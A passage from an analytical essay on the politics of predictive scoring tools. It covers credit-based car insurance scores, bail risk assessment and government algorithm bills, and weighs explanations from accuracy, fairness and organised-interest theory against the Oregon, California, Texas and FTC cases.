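| A good forecast can lead to a bad decision | The forecast does not show which action would help, and the action can change the outcome | Setting higher bail for people with high predicted risk can make them more likely to reoffend |
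| The target is a stand-in | Developers predict what is on record | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| Conditions differ from the training data | Accuracy measured in one place may not hold in another | In some areas that use one pretrial tool, violent reoffending is over ten times rarer than in its data, so courts detain too many people |
| Much of life is unpredictable | More data may not help | Epic's sepsis tool scored far below its advertised AUC |
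| Error rates differ between groups | A calibrated score cannot equalise false positive rates when underlying rates differ | Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool after critics found racial bias in a similar one |
| People can't contest the result | Proper explanations and appeals use up the staff time that automation was meant to save | None of eight systems studied offered an adequate way to challenge a decision |
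| People adapt to the measure | The score stops measuring what it did | A proposed kidney-transplant score would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed young |

Wang and colleagues tested the list on eight systems with serious consequences, chosen from 47 possible examples they found in 387 articles, reports and web pages. One is COMPAS, a recidivism score, and the others cover hiring, lending, life insurance and similar decisions. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system, but the evidence is uneven. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven flaws is partial or circumstantial, which the researchers attribute mostly to a lack of public information.

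They conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, and offer 27 questions that the developer should have to answer first. This is a strong ground for challenge because it holds developers to their own claims. A city council that can't agree on what fairness means can still ask a vendor for evidence that its tool works on people like the city's residents.

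But the argument doesn't explain well which practices survive. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose systems that were still in use. If all eight have all seven flaws and all eight had survived, the flaws can't be what separates the practices that survive from those that don't. Their study does suggest that the burden of proof matters a great deal, since critics have had to show harm one system at a time. The Houston ruling suggests something similar. A court that accepts "blunt tools" will not demand proof of validity, so the demand has to come from a regulator or a buyer with the power to refuse.

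Another objection is that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs to know only whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues, who take this example from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors, reply that they have found no real policy problem like it. Insurance pricing probably comes closer than most, because an insurer setting a premium wants to know what a customer will cost and does not have to change how she drives. This may partly explain why demands for proof have been less of a problem for credit-based insurance scores than they might be for a tool that chooses which families to investigate.

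### Accurate about what?

Any test of accuracy compares forecasts with recorded outcomes. Suppose 30% of people in each of two neighbourhoods will commit an offence in the next two years. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 60% of its offenders, but arrest only 30% in the second. The arrest rates are then 18% and 9%, and an accurate score for arrest will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although they offend no more often. Checking the score against later arrests would confirm it, because the same patrols produced both those arrests and the ones used to build the score.

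Social scientists have long asked whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. Coston and Kawakami (2022) apply that question to algorithms in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They turn it into a set of questions for a developer to settle before building anything, including whether the predictive task makes sense.

The problem also came up in Houston, where one of the teachers' own experts agreed there was good evidence that the scores correlated with effectiveness. But the question he was answering defined effectiveness as a teacher's effect on standardised test results. Once that definition was in place, the teachers had lost most of the argument about validity.

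Insurance records have gaps too. An insurer's data contain only the claims customers filed, and a driver with savings may pay for a small dent herself when a poorer driver would claim. A credit score could therefore partly predict who claims after an accident, as well as who has an accident. For a critic who thinks car insurance should reward careful driving, that is a serious flaw. It hardly counts as one under American rating law, which ties premiums to expected losses, because a filed claim is a loss however the driver behaved. Since the legal standard treats the recorded outcome as the real one, insurers can show that their scores are valid much more easily than courts or police can.

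The traffic violations on a driving record partly reflect policing, because police may stop members of some groups more often. Yet in a 2024 survey sponsored by the Casualty Actuarial Society, state insurance regulators worried less about driving records than about factors such as homeownership and occupation, and most had concerns about credit scores.

The same survey is the best direct evidence on whether regulators think accuracy is enough. Many respondents said that actuarial soundness, meaning roughly that prices match expected costs, does not show that pricing is free of bias. Most wanted insurers to supply statistical fairness tests and explain the variables they use. Only 10 of the 50 state departments answered, so "most" may mean as few as six. Those that answered are also probably more worried about algorithmic bias than the rest.

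Some actuaries see no problem to solve. Roosevelt Mosley, a past president of the society, told Actuarial Review that all the work on credit-based insurance scores has shown that they lack the negative effects people claimed. Most regulators who disagree with him have not acted on their concerns. Few of the departments that answered were working on algorithmic bias in their own states, and most thought it would be better handled nationally, through the NAIC.

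## The case that ideas of fairness and blame decide

When insurers defended credit scores as accurate, many regulators and legislators asked whether customers deserved the higher prices. According to the fairness explanation, the answer determines whether a practice survives or gets banned.

The sociologist Barbara Kiviat has developed this idea furthest. *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (Kiviat, 2019) traces the American dispute over credit scores in car insurance from the early 1990s, using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from regulatory and legislative debates. Car insurance is a demanding test because both the law and professional habit there favour actuarial fairness, the idea that each customer should pay in line with their expected cost, so accuracy should be especially persuasive. Most regulators accepted within a few years that the scores predict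 claims, yet the dispute went on for decades, through five congressional hearings and at least 17 state investigations.

Kiviat concludes that a prediction causes the least trouble when people can tell a story about why it works that does not blame anyone for something beyond their control, and when it groups people by good and bad conduct, roughly as they would themselves. Her evidence is mostly public speech, so it is a better guide to which arguments people made than to why they made them.

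### Why does the score predict?

Insurers objected to having to explain why the scores predict losses. In 1996 the NAIC added a section on causal relationships to a draft white paper, and the American Insurance Association, a trade group, withdrew its support. An Allstate attorney told Congress in 2003 that the company relied on the scores' predictive power, not on any explanation for it. The actuary Michael Miller gave the best defence of this position at a Florida hearing in 2009. He said that past accidents don't cause future accidents either, so if insurers had to prove why a factor predicts losses, every factor would fail.

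Miller was probably right about proof, but most of the policymakers asked instead whether the link was "logical" or "common sense", because they needed a believable explanation to work out who was to blame.

The industry attributed the link between poor credit and insurance claims to carelessness. Fair Isaac, now FICO, wrote that people with good credit habits tend to be careful in general, including in how they drive and look after their cars. An insurance executive told a Michigan hearing in 2002 that people who don't repay debts are likely the same people who run red lights.

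Critics argued that low income could explain why people with poor credit file more insurance claims, even if they don't have more accidents. Suppose two drivers each do $700 of damage to their own cars. The first has savings and a policy with a $1,000 deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, so she files nothing. The second chose a $250 deductible because she couldn't afford a large repair bill, and she claims $450. They drove equally badly, but only the second has a claim on her record, and the same shortage of money may also have made her late with her credit card payments. Jay Bradford, the Arkansas insurance commissioner, made this argument to other regulators in 2009. At a House hearing the next year, Congressman Al Green asked repeatedly whether credit scores predict accidents, until a witness admitted that he had seen no study showing it.

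Both explanations fit the correlation between scores and claims, so more evidence of that correlation can't settle which is right. Although American rating law doesn't require an answer, many policymakers needed one because they were willing to charge people more for being irresponsible but not for being poor.

Critics also asked why people had low scores, and pointed to medical emergencies, divorce, job loss and discrimination by lenders. Some models counted gaps in a credit file against the customer, although the lender had failed to report the information. During the 2007–08 financial crisis, banks cut credit limits, which lowered the scores of people whose own behaviour had not changed. Fair Isaac replied that customers could still control their balances, which was an argument about blame, although the industry had said blame was irrelevant.

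### Pulling equal scores apart

Someone who missed payments because she lost her job can have the same credit score as someone who never bothered to open the bills. Policymakers required insurers to treat these two people differently. Kiviat uses the term "de-commensuration" for this response, which separates people the score had grouped together.

NCOIL's model law, which 29 states adopted in whole or in part, lists "extraordinary life circumstances" for which insurers should make exceptions. They include serious illness, the death of a spouse, identity theft, involuntary job loss lasting three months or more, divorce and military deployment overseas. People choose to divorce or enlist, so legislators were protecting people from the effects of respectable choices as well as bad luck. They applied the same idea to lenders' credit checks, which can lower an applicant's score. The model law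 counts several mortgage checks within 30 days as one, because comparing lenders is prudent.

Adjusting scores for hardships outside a customer's control works best when the hardship is a discrete event. A customer can send her insurer a letter showing that she was laid off, but a letter can't remove the effects of decades of housing segregation from her score. Many states forbid scoring models to use race or income. Kiviat calls those rules essentially symbolic, because insurers said they already did not collect that information and other data can reflect it.

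### Telematics and public opinion

Insurance regulators have barely questioned the use of telematics data in pricing, although a device that records every hard stop is among the most intrusive ways to collect data on a customer. Kiviat argues that this is because telematics meets both of her conditions. Most people believe that dangerous drivers stay dangerous, and charging more for hard braking seems to punish the right people. Her theory also fits the few objections that regulators did raise, such as the worry that pricing by time of day would penalise people who work night shifts.

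Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, tested whether the public makes similar distinctions by surveying 1,095 American adults, selected by the polling firm YouGov in February 2019 to represent the country. Each person considered a car insurer predicting claims and a lender predicting missed repayments, and rated 16 types of data for each company on a five-point scale from "very fair" to "very unfair". Kiviat told them that, according to the company's statistical analysis, every type helped to predict the outcome.

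| Type of data | Fair for a car insurer to use | Fair for a lender to use |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |
| Device that records braking, acceleration and turns | 50% | Not asked |
| Device that records where or when someone drives | About 30% | Not asked |

The percentages combine "somewhat fair" and "very fair". Respondents had been told that all the data were predictive, so predictive power alone can't explain the gaps. People also don't accept every record of their behaviour just because they chose that behaviour, since web browsing, social media activity and grocery purchases came out at the bottom of both lists, alongside race and sex.

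Kiviat also asked people to explain some of their ratings in their own words. A few of those who thought a use was fair pointed to the statistics, but far more gave a reason of their own, usually that people behave the same way in similar situations (someone who pays the cable bill on time will repay a loan) or that the data reveal character. Those who thought a use was unfair mostly objected that it lumped together people who were morally different. One wrote of night driving, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." Few people saw that problem with hard braking. Respondents split almost evenly on whether it was fair for lenders to count how often someone had moved house (36% fair, 37% unfair), because a move can follow either an eviction or a promotion.

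The survey supports Kiviat's account of how people judge scores, but it fits poorly with the idea that these judgments decide which practices survive. Only about a third of respondents thought car insurers should use credit scores, yet most states allow it. Sex was among the lowest-rated factors, but only a handful of states ban its use in car insurance. Regulators have been silent on telematics, although respondents were divided, with 20% calling the data on driving style very fair and 19% very unfair. The survey did not measure how much people cared, and opinions are unlikely to change laws if nobody acts on them.

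### Why low scorers rarely organise

One possible reason for the inaction is that a score gives people little to organise around. Krippner and the sociologist Daniel Hirschman developed this argument in 2022, building on her contrast between insurers' cells and lenders' points. A young unmarried woman shares her cell with other young unmarried women, and they can recognise one another, whereas two borrowers can have the same number of points for entirely different reasons and nothing else in common.

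Krippner and Hirschman compare the National Organization for Women's long fight against sex-based insurance prices with its campaign against sex discrimination in lending, which faded soon after lenders adopted credit scoring in the mid-1970s. Even a simple scoring system from the 1960s, at the retailer Montgomery Ward, allowed about 750,000 combinations of factors, according to Actuarial Review's *A Traveler's Guide to the Categorization Highway*. A lender that refused a woman credit needed to give her only four reasons, so she could hardly tell whether her sex had mattered, let alone find others in her position.

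A problem with the comparison is that Congress banned sex discrimination in lending just before the campaign faded. Krippner and Hirschman reply that scoring let discrimination continue by other means, and that feminists understood this at the time.

Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, also sociologists, raise a different objection in Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues' *Comment and Reply*, an exchange about the 2022 article. They show that a table of car injuries by sex, seat belt use and location converts directly into individual scores, so the two systems present the same data in different ways. Scores can also create groups of their own, such as "subprime" borrowers. In their view, modern scoring is hard to fight because it draws on a constant flow of data about behaviour, which makes the result look like a person's own doing. Krippner and Hirschman concede that collective action is still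 possible under scoring, though less likely. They still think the difference between the two systems matters, because sex and age exist as social groups before any insurer uses them, while a credit band exists only because someone calculated it.

Credit-based insurance scores fit this fairly well. They were controversial for decades, but the resistance Kiviat describes came largely from regulators and legislators, with testimony from individual customers and consumer advocates. Low-score drivers had no movement comparable to NOW.

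### Fairness as a defence of scoring

Ideas about blame can protect the use of scores as well as threaten it. Whenever a state came close to a ban, insurers argued that careless people cost more to insure, so charging everyone the same makes careful people pay for them. In 2006 polls suggested that Oregon voters would pass a ballot measure against credit scoring in insurance. The industry spent $5 million on advertising and, by Kiviat's account, turned public opinion around by arguing that people with good credit should not subsidise people with bad credit.

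Arithmetic helps explain why legislators readily created exceptions but rarely banned scores outright. Suppose an insurer has 100 drivers, and charges the 50 with high scores $1,000 each and the 50 with low scores $1,400. If a new law exempts five low scorers who were ill or widowed from the $400 surcharge, the insurer loses $2,000, which it can recover by charging everyone $20 more. If the law instead bans the score, everyone pays $1,200, so each high scorer pays $200 more. Policymakers had argued at length that many low scorers did not deserve a surcharge, but rarely that high scorers did not deserve their discount, so they had no good answer for the drivers who would lose it. Kiviat counted only two bans that had passed after long legislative debate, in Massachusetts and Maryland.

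In a 2025 law review article, Pantin makes an egalitarian case for risk-based pricing that doesn't depend on blame, although most people assume that equal prices are the egalitarian choice. Pantin compares how much each customer gains from being insured, which is the most they would pay for insurance minus its price. In one example, two people buy health insurance from a company with no running costs, and each would pay 25% more than their expected medical bills to avoid the uncertainty.

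| | Customer with a genetic disease | Healthier customer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected medical costs | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Most they would pay for cover | $6,250 | $4,375 |
| Gain if both pay $4,250 | $2,000 | $125 |
| Gain if each pays their expected cost | $1,250 | $875 |

Insurance works only if people pool their risks, so Pantin thinks neither customer has a greater claim to the gains. Risk-based prices divide those gains more equally. Society may still owe the customer with the disease some help, but on this view it should provide that help outside the price of insurance.

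The argument depends on a dollar being worth the same to both people. That is hard to accept for credit-based insurance scores if the low-income explanation is even partly true, because the people paying more would then often be those who need the money most. Pantin also treats insurance as voluntary, but the law requires most American drivers to buy car insurance. The argument is more useful as a clue to why many people sincerely feel that charging by risk is fair, even when it hurts someone who has done nothing wrong.

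### Changes in detail, not in outcome

The main objection to the fairness explanation is that moral unease seems to change how companies use a score much more often than whether they use it. Insurers in most states now make exceptions for divorce and illness but still price by credit. Kiviat's theory is mainly about which predictions cause controversy, and a practice can survive thirty years of controversy.

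Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and former insider in the campaign against biased algorithms, thinks it has a similar record. He co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and, with Wang and colleagues, the attack on predictive optimization. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he judges the movement "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He credits it with making companies and governments answer for biased systems, and lists a few partial successes. Amazon scrapped a tool for screening job applicants after finding it was biased against women, Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, and British police altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods.

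Narayanan thinks such successes are rare because unequal treatment is seldom the whole problem. Some tools are stopgaps for institutions that work badly with or without them. Others harm people mainly by denying them an explanation or an appeal. Houston's teachers and the Dutch opponents of SyRI won on such grounds, without having to prove bias. Many of the remaining disputes are about redistribution. In 2016 reporters found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost. How far a company should have to make up for the history behind such a gap is a political question, and he notes that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States.

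A focus on bias can even help a doubtful product, because a tool could treat men and women identically and still be close to random. Companies that sell automated hiring tools advertise that they have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its tool predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, which rates applicants from video interviews, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

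Narayanan's conclusion rests on prominent examples and his own experience, so it can't show how many harmful tools companies never launched because they feared a scandal. He also concentrates on discrimination, though people object to algorithms for other moral reasons too. The strongest case for the fairness explanation may be England's 2020 exam grades, which the government abandoned without a court ruling. Marking students down for other people's past results is among the clearest examples in these disputes of blaming people for something they did not do. Unlike low-score drivers, the students also all got their results on the same day, and many already knew one another.

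## The case that organised interests decide

Unlike England's exam students, most people harmed by a score each lose a fairly small amount. The people who gain from it are usually few, rich and well informed, and they can often move the decision to a forum that suits them. According to the fourth explanation, this imbalance settles most disputes, whatever the law, the statistics or the moral arguments.

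### Why small groups often beat large ones

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a small group can out-lobby a larger one that has more at stake in total. Suppose a scoring tool earns its seller $2 million a year and costs 100,000 people $50 each, or $5 million in all. None of them has a reason to spend more than $50 fighting the tool, and most will spend nothing, because one small donation won't change the result and they will save the $50 anyway if others win. The seller keeps the whole benefit of its lobbying, so it could sensibly spend up to $2 million a year.

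Olson thought that large groups lobby well only if they already exist for some other purpose and can reward or compel their members, as unions and professional associations do. Houston's teachers already had a union when scoring began. Krippner and Hirschman blame scoring itself for the lack of a movement among low-score drivers, but Olson would expect almost any large group of strangers not to organise. The National Organization for Women's long campaign against sex-based pricing fits his theory less well, since women would have got equal prices whether or not they joined. According to *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005), political scientists have also found poor support for his argument in explaining business lobbying, where it should work best.

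The political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics by asking separately who gains from a policy and who bears its burdens. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's 1980 book, summarises them. The examples here come from disputes over algorithms.

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | A state agency buys a vendor's scoring tool |
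| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | A state bans credit scores in insurance |
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | A teachers' union fights a school district's ratings |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A government raises a whole year's exam grades |

The second kind is named for the enterprising person who must organise the many who would gain. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter on the theory, argues that politics partly determines who gains and who loses, and that a side likely to lose under one kind of politics will try to turn it into another.

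Wilson thought the popular theory that industries capture their regulators was too simple. Besides interests, he gave a lot of weight to ideas, including what officials had learned at college.

### Oregon's Measure 42

Oregon's Measure 42, which insurers campaigned against in 2006, would have barred them from basing premiums even partly on a customer's credit. Its sponsor, Bill Sizemore, was an anti-tax activist who had put many measures on the state's ballot. He told Claims Journal (2006) that credit scoring was "a way to gouge the people least likely to fight back", which is close to Olson's point.

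*Oregon defeats Measure 42; insurers can continue to use credit scores* (Insurance Journal, 2006) quotes the head of PCI, an insurers' trade group, as saying that nearly 80% of voters favoured the ban in June 2006. At least 18 states had considered curbs on credit scoring that year, and PCI feared that a loss in Oregon would encourage bans elsewhere, both on credit scoring and on other pricing factors.

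PropertyCasualty360's *Oregon Voters OK Credit Scoring* (2006) reports that the industry spent about $4 million by its own count, or $5 million according to the advocacy group Consumers Union, while supporters of the ban spent very little. The industry's spending came to roughly $3 to $4 for each vote cast. Its campaign committee, Oregonians Against Insurance Rate Increases, argued that the measure would raise customers' bills, and PCI said that 60% to 70% of Oregonians would pay more. The ban lost in November by 65% to 35%, according to the final count in Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 42, Credit Score to Determine Insurance Premiums Initiative (2006)*.

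In Wilson's terms, the insurers turned entrepreneurial politics into majoritarian politics. At first the ban seemed to cost only a few companies, but by November many voters thought they would pay for it too. PCI may have overestimated how many people would pay more, but the ban did put a real discount at risk.

It is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the message. Without the money, few voters would have heard that they might pay more, but a weaker argument might not have persuaded so many of them, however much was spent. The measure's sponsor, Sizemore, may also have hurt its chances. A Consumers Union lawyer said many Oregon groups were reluctant to speak up because of him, according to Insurance Journal's *Oregon Credit Scoring Measure Picks Up National Endorsement* (2006).

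### California's Proposition 25

California's bail industry helped to defeat a risk score, unlike the industry in Oregon that defended one. Courts in California set bail, the amount a defendant must put up to leave jail before trial. Defendants who can't afford it can pay a bail agent a non-refundable fee, usually around 10% of the bail. In August 2018 the legislature passed Senate Bill 10 to replace this system with risk assessment. Officials would use a tool to estimate the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. They would release people with low scores and hold people with high scores until a judge saw them, while local court rules would govern the middle group. Most people arrested for misdemeanours would be released within 12 hours without being scored.

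The law threatened to end an industry with about 2,500 agents and $560 million in fees in 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020). The industry had lost in the legislature, so it took the question to the voters. A lawyer filed for a referendum the day after the governor signed the law. The campaign spent about $2.8 million collecting signatures. The petition qualified in January 2019, which put the law on hold until the November 2020 vote.

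The law was due to take effect in October 2019, so the referendum let the bail business continue for at least another 13 months, whatever the voters decided. At the 2018 rate, the delay was worth about $600 million in fees, so a side can profit from moving a decision to another forum even if it loses there.

The funding figures below come from Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 25, Replace Cash Bail with Risk Assessments Referendum (2020)*.

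| | Yes (keep the new law) | No (return to cash bail) |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $15.3 million | $11.3 million |
| Largest donors | John Arnold, a former energy trader ($5 million); Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, and Connie Ballmer ($3 million each) | Triton Management Services ($3.3 million); Bankers Insurance Company and AIA Holdings ($1.1 million each) |
| Other supporters | Governor Gavin Newsom, the League of Women Voters of California | More than two dozen sheriffs, the state NAACP, the ACLU of Southern California |
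| Result | 43.6% | 56.4% |

The top ten donors to the bail industry's committee were all bail businesses, their owners, or companies that served or insured them. Civil rights groups opposed the law for different reasons. Human Rights Watch's *US Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020) argues that the tools learn from the records of a racially biased justice system and so repeat its bias. It also objects that whoever controls a tool can move the cut-off. With the same tool and the same accuracy, one county could release everyone who scores six or below on a ten-point scale, and another only those who score three or below. The law would also have let judges jail people before trial without setting bail.

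Human Rights Watch also opposed the bail industry and refused to join its campaign. It expected the law to put more people in jail, while sheriffs and bail agents expected it to free dangerous people. The industry's spokesman still adopted the civil rights argument, attacking "racially-biased computer algorithms". Another No group, the Committee Against Pretrial Racism, raised about $230,000, or 2% of the No side's total, so most of the money behind the argument about bias came from companies that wanted to keep cash bail.

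The side with more money lost, which is a problem for the simplest version of the interests explanation. A version that also considers what each side had at stake fits better. The bail industry was fighting for its existence, whereas the main donors on the other side were philanthropists who wanted to end cash bail and had no business that depended on risk scores. What a score replaces may matter as much as who sells it. The No vote repealed a law that required the scores but did not forbid courts to use them, so they remained lawful.

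### Bills on government algorithms

Lobbying is harder to see when a bill never reaches a vote. The Markup's *Why It's So Hard to Regulate Algorithms* reviewed nearly 40 state bills to study or regulate government agencies' use of algorithms. By January 2022, only one had passed, a Vermont law that created a task force.

The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, blames agencies that often would not tell legislators which algorithms they used, and technology companies and contractors that lobbied against the bills. In California, 26 industry groups signed a letter against a bill that only encouraged vendors to describe their tools' likely effects when bidding for contracts. Supporters had already dropped private companies from the bill, hoping it would pass more easily. The industry then argued that the bill would cost taxpayers millions.

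Washington State's Senate Bill 5116 drew many kinds of opposition, but its sponsor, Senator Bob Hasegawa, told The Markup that most of the pushback came from technology companies. As introduced in 2021, the bill required agencies to get the state's approval of a report on each algorithm, covering its purpose, data and testing for bias. Agencies already using algorithms had to comply within a year or stop using them.

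The public record shows milder opposition. Nobody testified against the bill at its first hearing, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SB 5116* (2021). A lobbyist for the Internet Association, a trade group, and another for the state's sheriffs and police chiefs testified as "other" rather than for or against. They asked which systems the bill would cover, and mentioned red light cameras and DNA analysis.

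The clearest opposition came from government. The Association of Washington Cities' *Senate looks to create new requirements for automated decision systems* (2022) objected to the staff time required, the lack of funding for the reports and the greater risk of lawsuits. Olson's logic applies to city governments about as well as to companies, because each city would bear the burden of the paperwork, while the benefits would be spread across residents who mostly don't know that an algorithm was used to judge them.

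The Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SB 5116* (2022) describes a softer draft of the bill from January 2022, which gave agencies until 2025 to report on algorithms already in use and put two agency representatives on the board that would review those algorithms. The budget committee scheduled a session on the bill for 7 February but took no action, according to BillTrack50. The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state* reports that a later version, SB 5356, also stalled in committee despite overwhelmingly positive testimony.

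Supporters of these bills may be right about the lobbying, but most of the evidence for it comes from them. Bills also die because they cost money or because committees run out of time. DeLong mentions that another reviewer asked Wilson what happens when nobody knows who will gain and who will lose. Washington was roughly in that position. Legislators there kept asking which systems agencies used, and a working group rejected the ACLU of Washington's proposal to survey agencies and find out.

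### Where the explanation works and where it struggles

The influence of organised interests explains well why bans are rare once a practice has been in use for years. By then, the companies that use a score have allies among the customers it favours, and agencies have built their routines around it. Washington's softer draft likewise accommodated people who already relied on existing systems by giving those systems extra time. If interests decide, a new practice, or one whose beneficiaries don't know they benefit, should be easier to stop.

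The claim that organised interests decide does not easily account for rich, organised industries that still lose. Massachusetts and Maryland restricted credit scoring despite insurers' opposition. In 2021 Colorado passed a law against discriminatory algorithms in insurance, although The Markup found that industry lobbyists were stopping much weaker bills elsewhere. American insurers also gave way quickly when state regulators barred price optimisation.

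A defender of the theory can reply that insurers cared less about price optimization. That may be true, but the same reply could explain any defeat unless an industry's stake can be measured by something other than how hard it fought. Olson made a similar complaint about rival theorists, who could say that any group that failed to organise must not have been badly hurt.

Insurers spent heavily in Oregon because the polls were against them. If they do the same elsewhere, they will spend most where a ban is most likely, and a simple comparison of states could make lobbying look useless even if it works. Researchers would do better to start with something that was in place before the dispute, such as the number of insurance jobs in each legislator's district, and see whether it predicts votes on the dozens of bans that legislators have proposed. Members of one chamber hear much the same arguments,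 so if their votes followed local insurance jobs, interests would be a likelier cause than the arguments. Researchers would have to use lobbying registers and successive drafts to study bills that die without a vote, as Washington's did.

Researchers could test the argument on its own with a survey. They would ask a random half of the sample whether to ban credit scores in insurance, and ask the other half the same question after telling them that people with good credit would pay more under a ban. If support was near 80% in the first group and near 35% in the second, the message alone could explain Oregon's result, and the industry's millions would have mattered mainly because they paid to deliver it. A much smaller gap would suggest that repetition, the lack of a funded reply or the sponsor's reputation mattered more.

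## Is accuracy enough? Credit scores in car insurance

The argument that won in Oregon was that people with good credit would pay more without credit scores. That argument depends on the scores predicting claims. Texas's insurance regulator had tested whether they do by early 2005, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reported on the question to Congress in 2007. Both concluded that the scores do predict claims, but the dispute continued.

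### Secret models

FICO released the first modern credit-based score for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. ChoicePoint, a data company, launched a competitor at about the same time. The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) describes how developers build such a score. They take old policies with known claims, look up what each customer's credit file contained when the policy period began, and find the credit variables that best predict the losses.

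Most models predict the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Suppose drivers with good credit and drivers with bad credit both pay $1,000 on average, but the insurer pays out $550 per driver in the first group and $750 in the second. Their premiums already reflect age, address and driving record, so the $200 gap comes from something those factors don't capture.

Competition spread the scores quickly. In the early 1990s Progressive used better predictions to find low-risk drivers whom other insurers were overcharging, and won some of them with lower prices. Its rivals had a strong reason to copy it, because an insurer that predicts badly is left with customers who cost more than they pay. By the time of the FTC's report, all of the fifteen largest car insurers, with 72% of the market, used credit-based scores.

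Regulators had little to inspect because insurers treated their models as trade secrets. Where a state required publication, most insurers used a different model there to keep competitors from copying the one they used elsewhere. ChoicePoint, though, published some of its models. Virginia's insurance bureau reported in 1999 that neither race nor income alone was a reliable predictor of credit scores, but it gave so little detail that the FTC could not tell how strong the relationship was.

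Insurers also supplied much of the early evidence, so regulators who doubted it needed their own data. In 2000 an actuary at MetLife reported that car insurance customers with the worst credit histories often had loss ratios about 50% higher than those with the best. Insurance trade associations paid for a larger study, published in 2003, that reached a similar conclusion.

### Texas tests a suspicion

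The Texas legislature ordered such a study in 2003. Jose Montemayor, the state's insurance commissioner, suspected that credit scores predicted claims only because they overlapped with other factors. If the scores had added no predictive power of their own, he could have banned them as a stand-in for an illegal factor, such as race. He explained this in a letter to the governor and legislative leaders at the start of the second report (Texas Department of Insurance, 2005).

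The first report, the Texas Department of Insurance's *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004), compared scores with claims and race, using policies from six large insurers. Earlier studies had used the racial make-up of ZIP codes, but the department matched individual policyholders to state records of their race. Black policyholders had average scores 10% to 35% worse than white policyholders, depending on the insurer. For Hispanic policyholders, whom the department identified by surname, the gap was 5% to 25%. Scores were also strongly related to claims, but the department could not yet say whether other factors explained the link.

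The second report tested that with data from four car insurers, covering almost two million vehicle years (one car insured for one year). For each insurer, the department modelled the chance of a liability claim from the factors insurers already used, such as territory, driving record and a class based on age, sex, marital status and use of the car. Then it checked how much the credit score added to the model's accuracy.

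The 10% of policyholders with the worst credit scores typically had 1.5 to 2 times the claims of the 10% with the best. The gap was about as large after the department accounted for the other factors. In car insurance, only the driver's class was consistently more important than credit, which mattered about as much as territory and driving record. Low scorers made more claims, but their average claim was about the same size.

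Montemayor gave up his suspicion and told the legislature that he had no legal basis for a ban. Texas law treats a classification as fair if actuarial evidence supports it, and he thought banning every factor with an uneven effect on racial groups would mean charging everyone the same. He also opposed a tight cap on credit-based price differences, because the limit would be a guess about what the public would accept.

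But Montemayor didn't think accuracy settled the matter. If credit scoring only divided Texans, he wrote, "its continued use to any degree may simply not be worth it", and the legislature could phase it out. The legislature kept it. State law still requires the commissioner to set the allowable differences in rates due solely to credit scores, the kind of limit that Montemayor had said he had no objective way to choose.

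### The federal study and its critics

In 2003, Congress asked for a national study. Five insurers with 27% of the car insurance market gave the FTC records of policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The records included claims and a ChoicePoint score for the first driver on each policy. The FTC weighted them to represent car owners nationwide.

Insurers paid out almost twice as much for damage to other people's property on the lowest-scoring tenth of customers as on the highest-scoring tenth. The ratio was 1.7 after the FTC allowed for age, driving history and other standard factors. The lowest tenth made only 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, so most made none in a given year. A low score is therefore a poor reason to call any one driver dangerous, but an insurer needs only the average for the group.

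The FTC also estimated how using credit scores would change premiums if premiums followed predicted costs. Premiums would fall for 59% of customers, by a median of 13%, and rise for the other 41%, by a median of 16%. A ban would reverse these changes, so more customers would lose than gain.

Consumer and civil rights groups criticized the source of the data. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that they compared the project to a government study of smoking that used data selected by tobacco companies. Birny Birnbaum, a former insurance regulator, called the report "simply advocacy for insurers" in a statement from the Consumer Federation of America (2007). One FTC commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented.

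The critics had a point, because the records came from a dataset that insurers' trade associations had commissioned for the 2003 study, and the five firms took part voluntarily. As its main safeguard, the FTC checked the results against a separate database of claims reported by most large insurers. The pattern was similar for the same year but weaker for some types of cover in the following six months. ChoicePoint ran that database and also sold the score being tested, so the check was not fully independent. The Texas results are more reassuring, since a regulator who had hoped for a different answer found a gap of about the same size.

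Birnbaum also complained that nobody could explain the link, and the FTC acknowledged that it couldn't either. It tested the theory that people with low scores spend less on car maintenance. If that were the main reason, the gap between low and high scorers should almost disappear for new cars. Low scorers cost insurers 1.81 times as much as high scorers among the oldest cars and 1.68 times as much among the newest, so poor maintenance could explain only a small part of the gap. The FTC had no good data to test the effects of financial stress, caution or miles driven.

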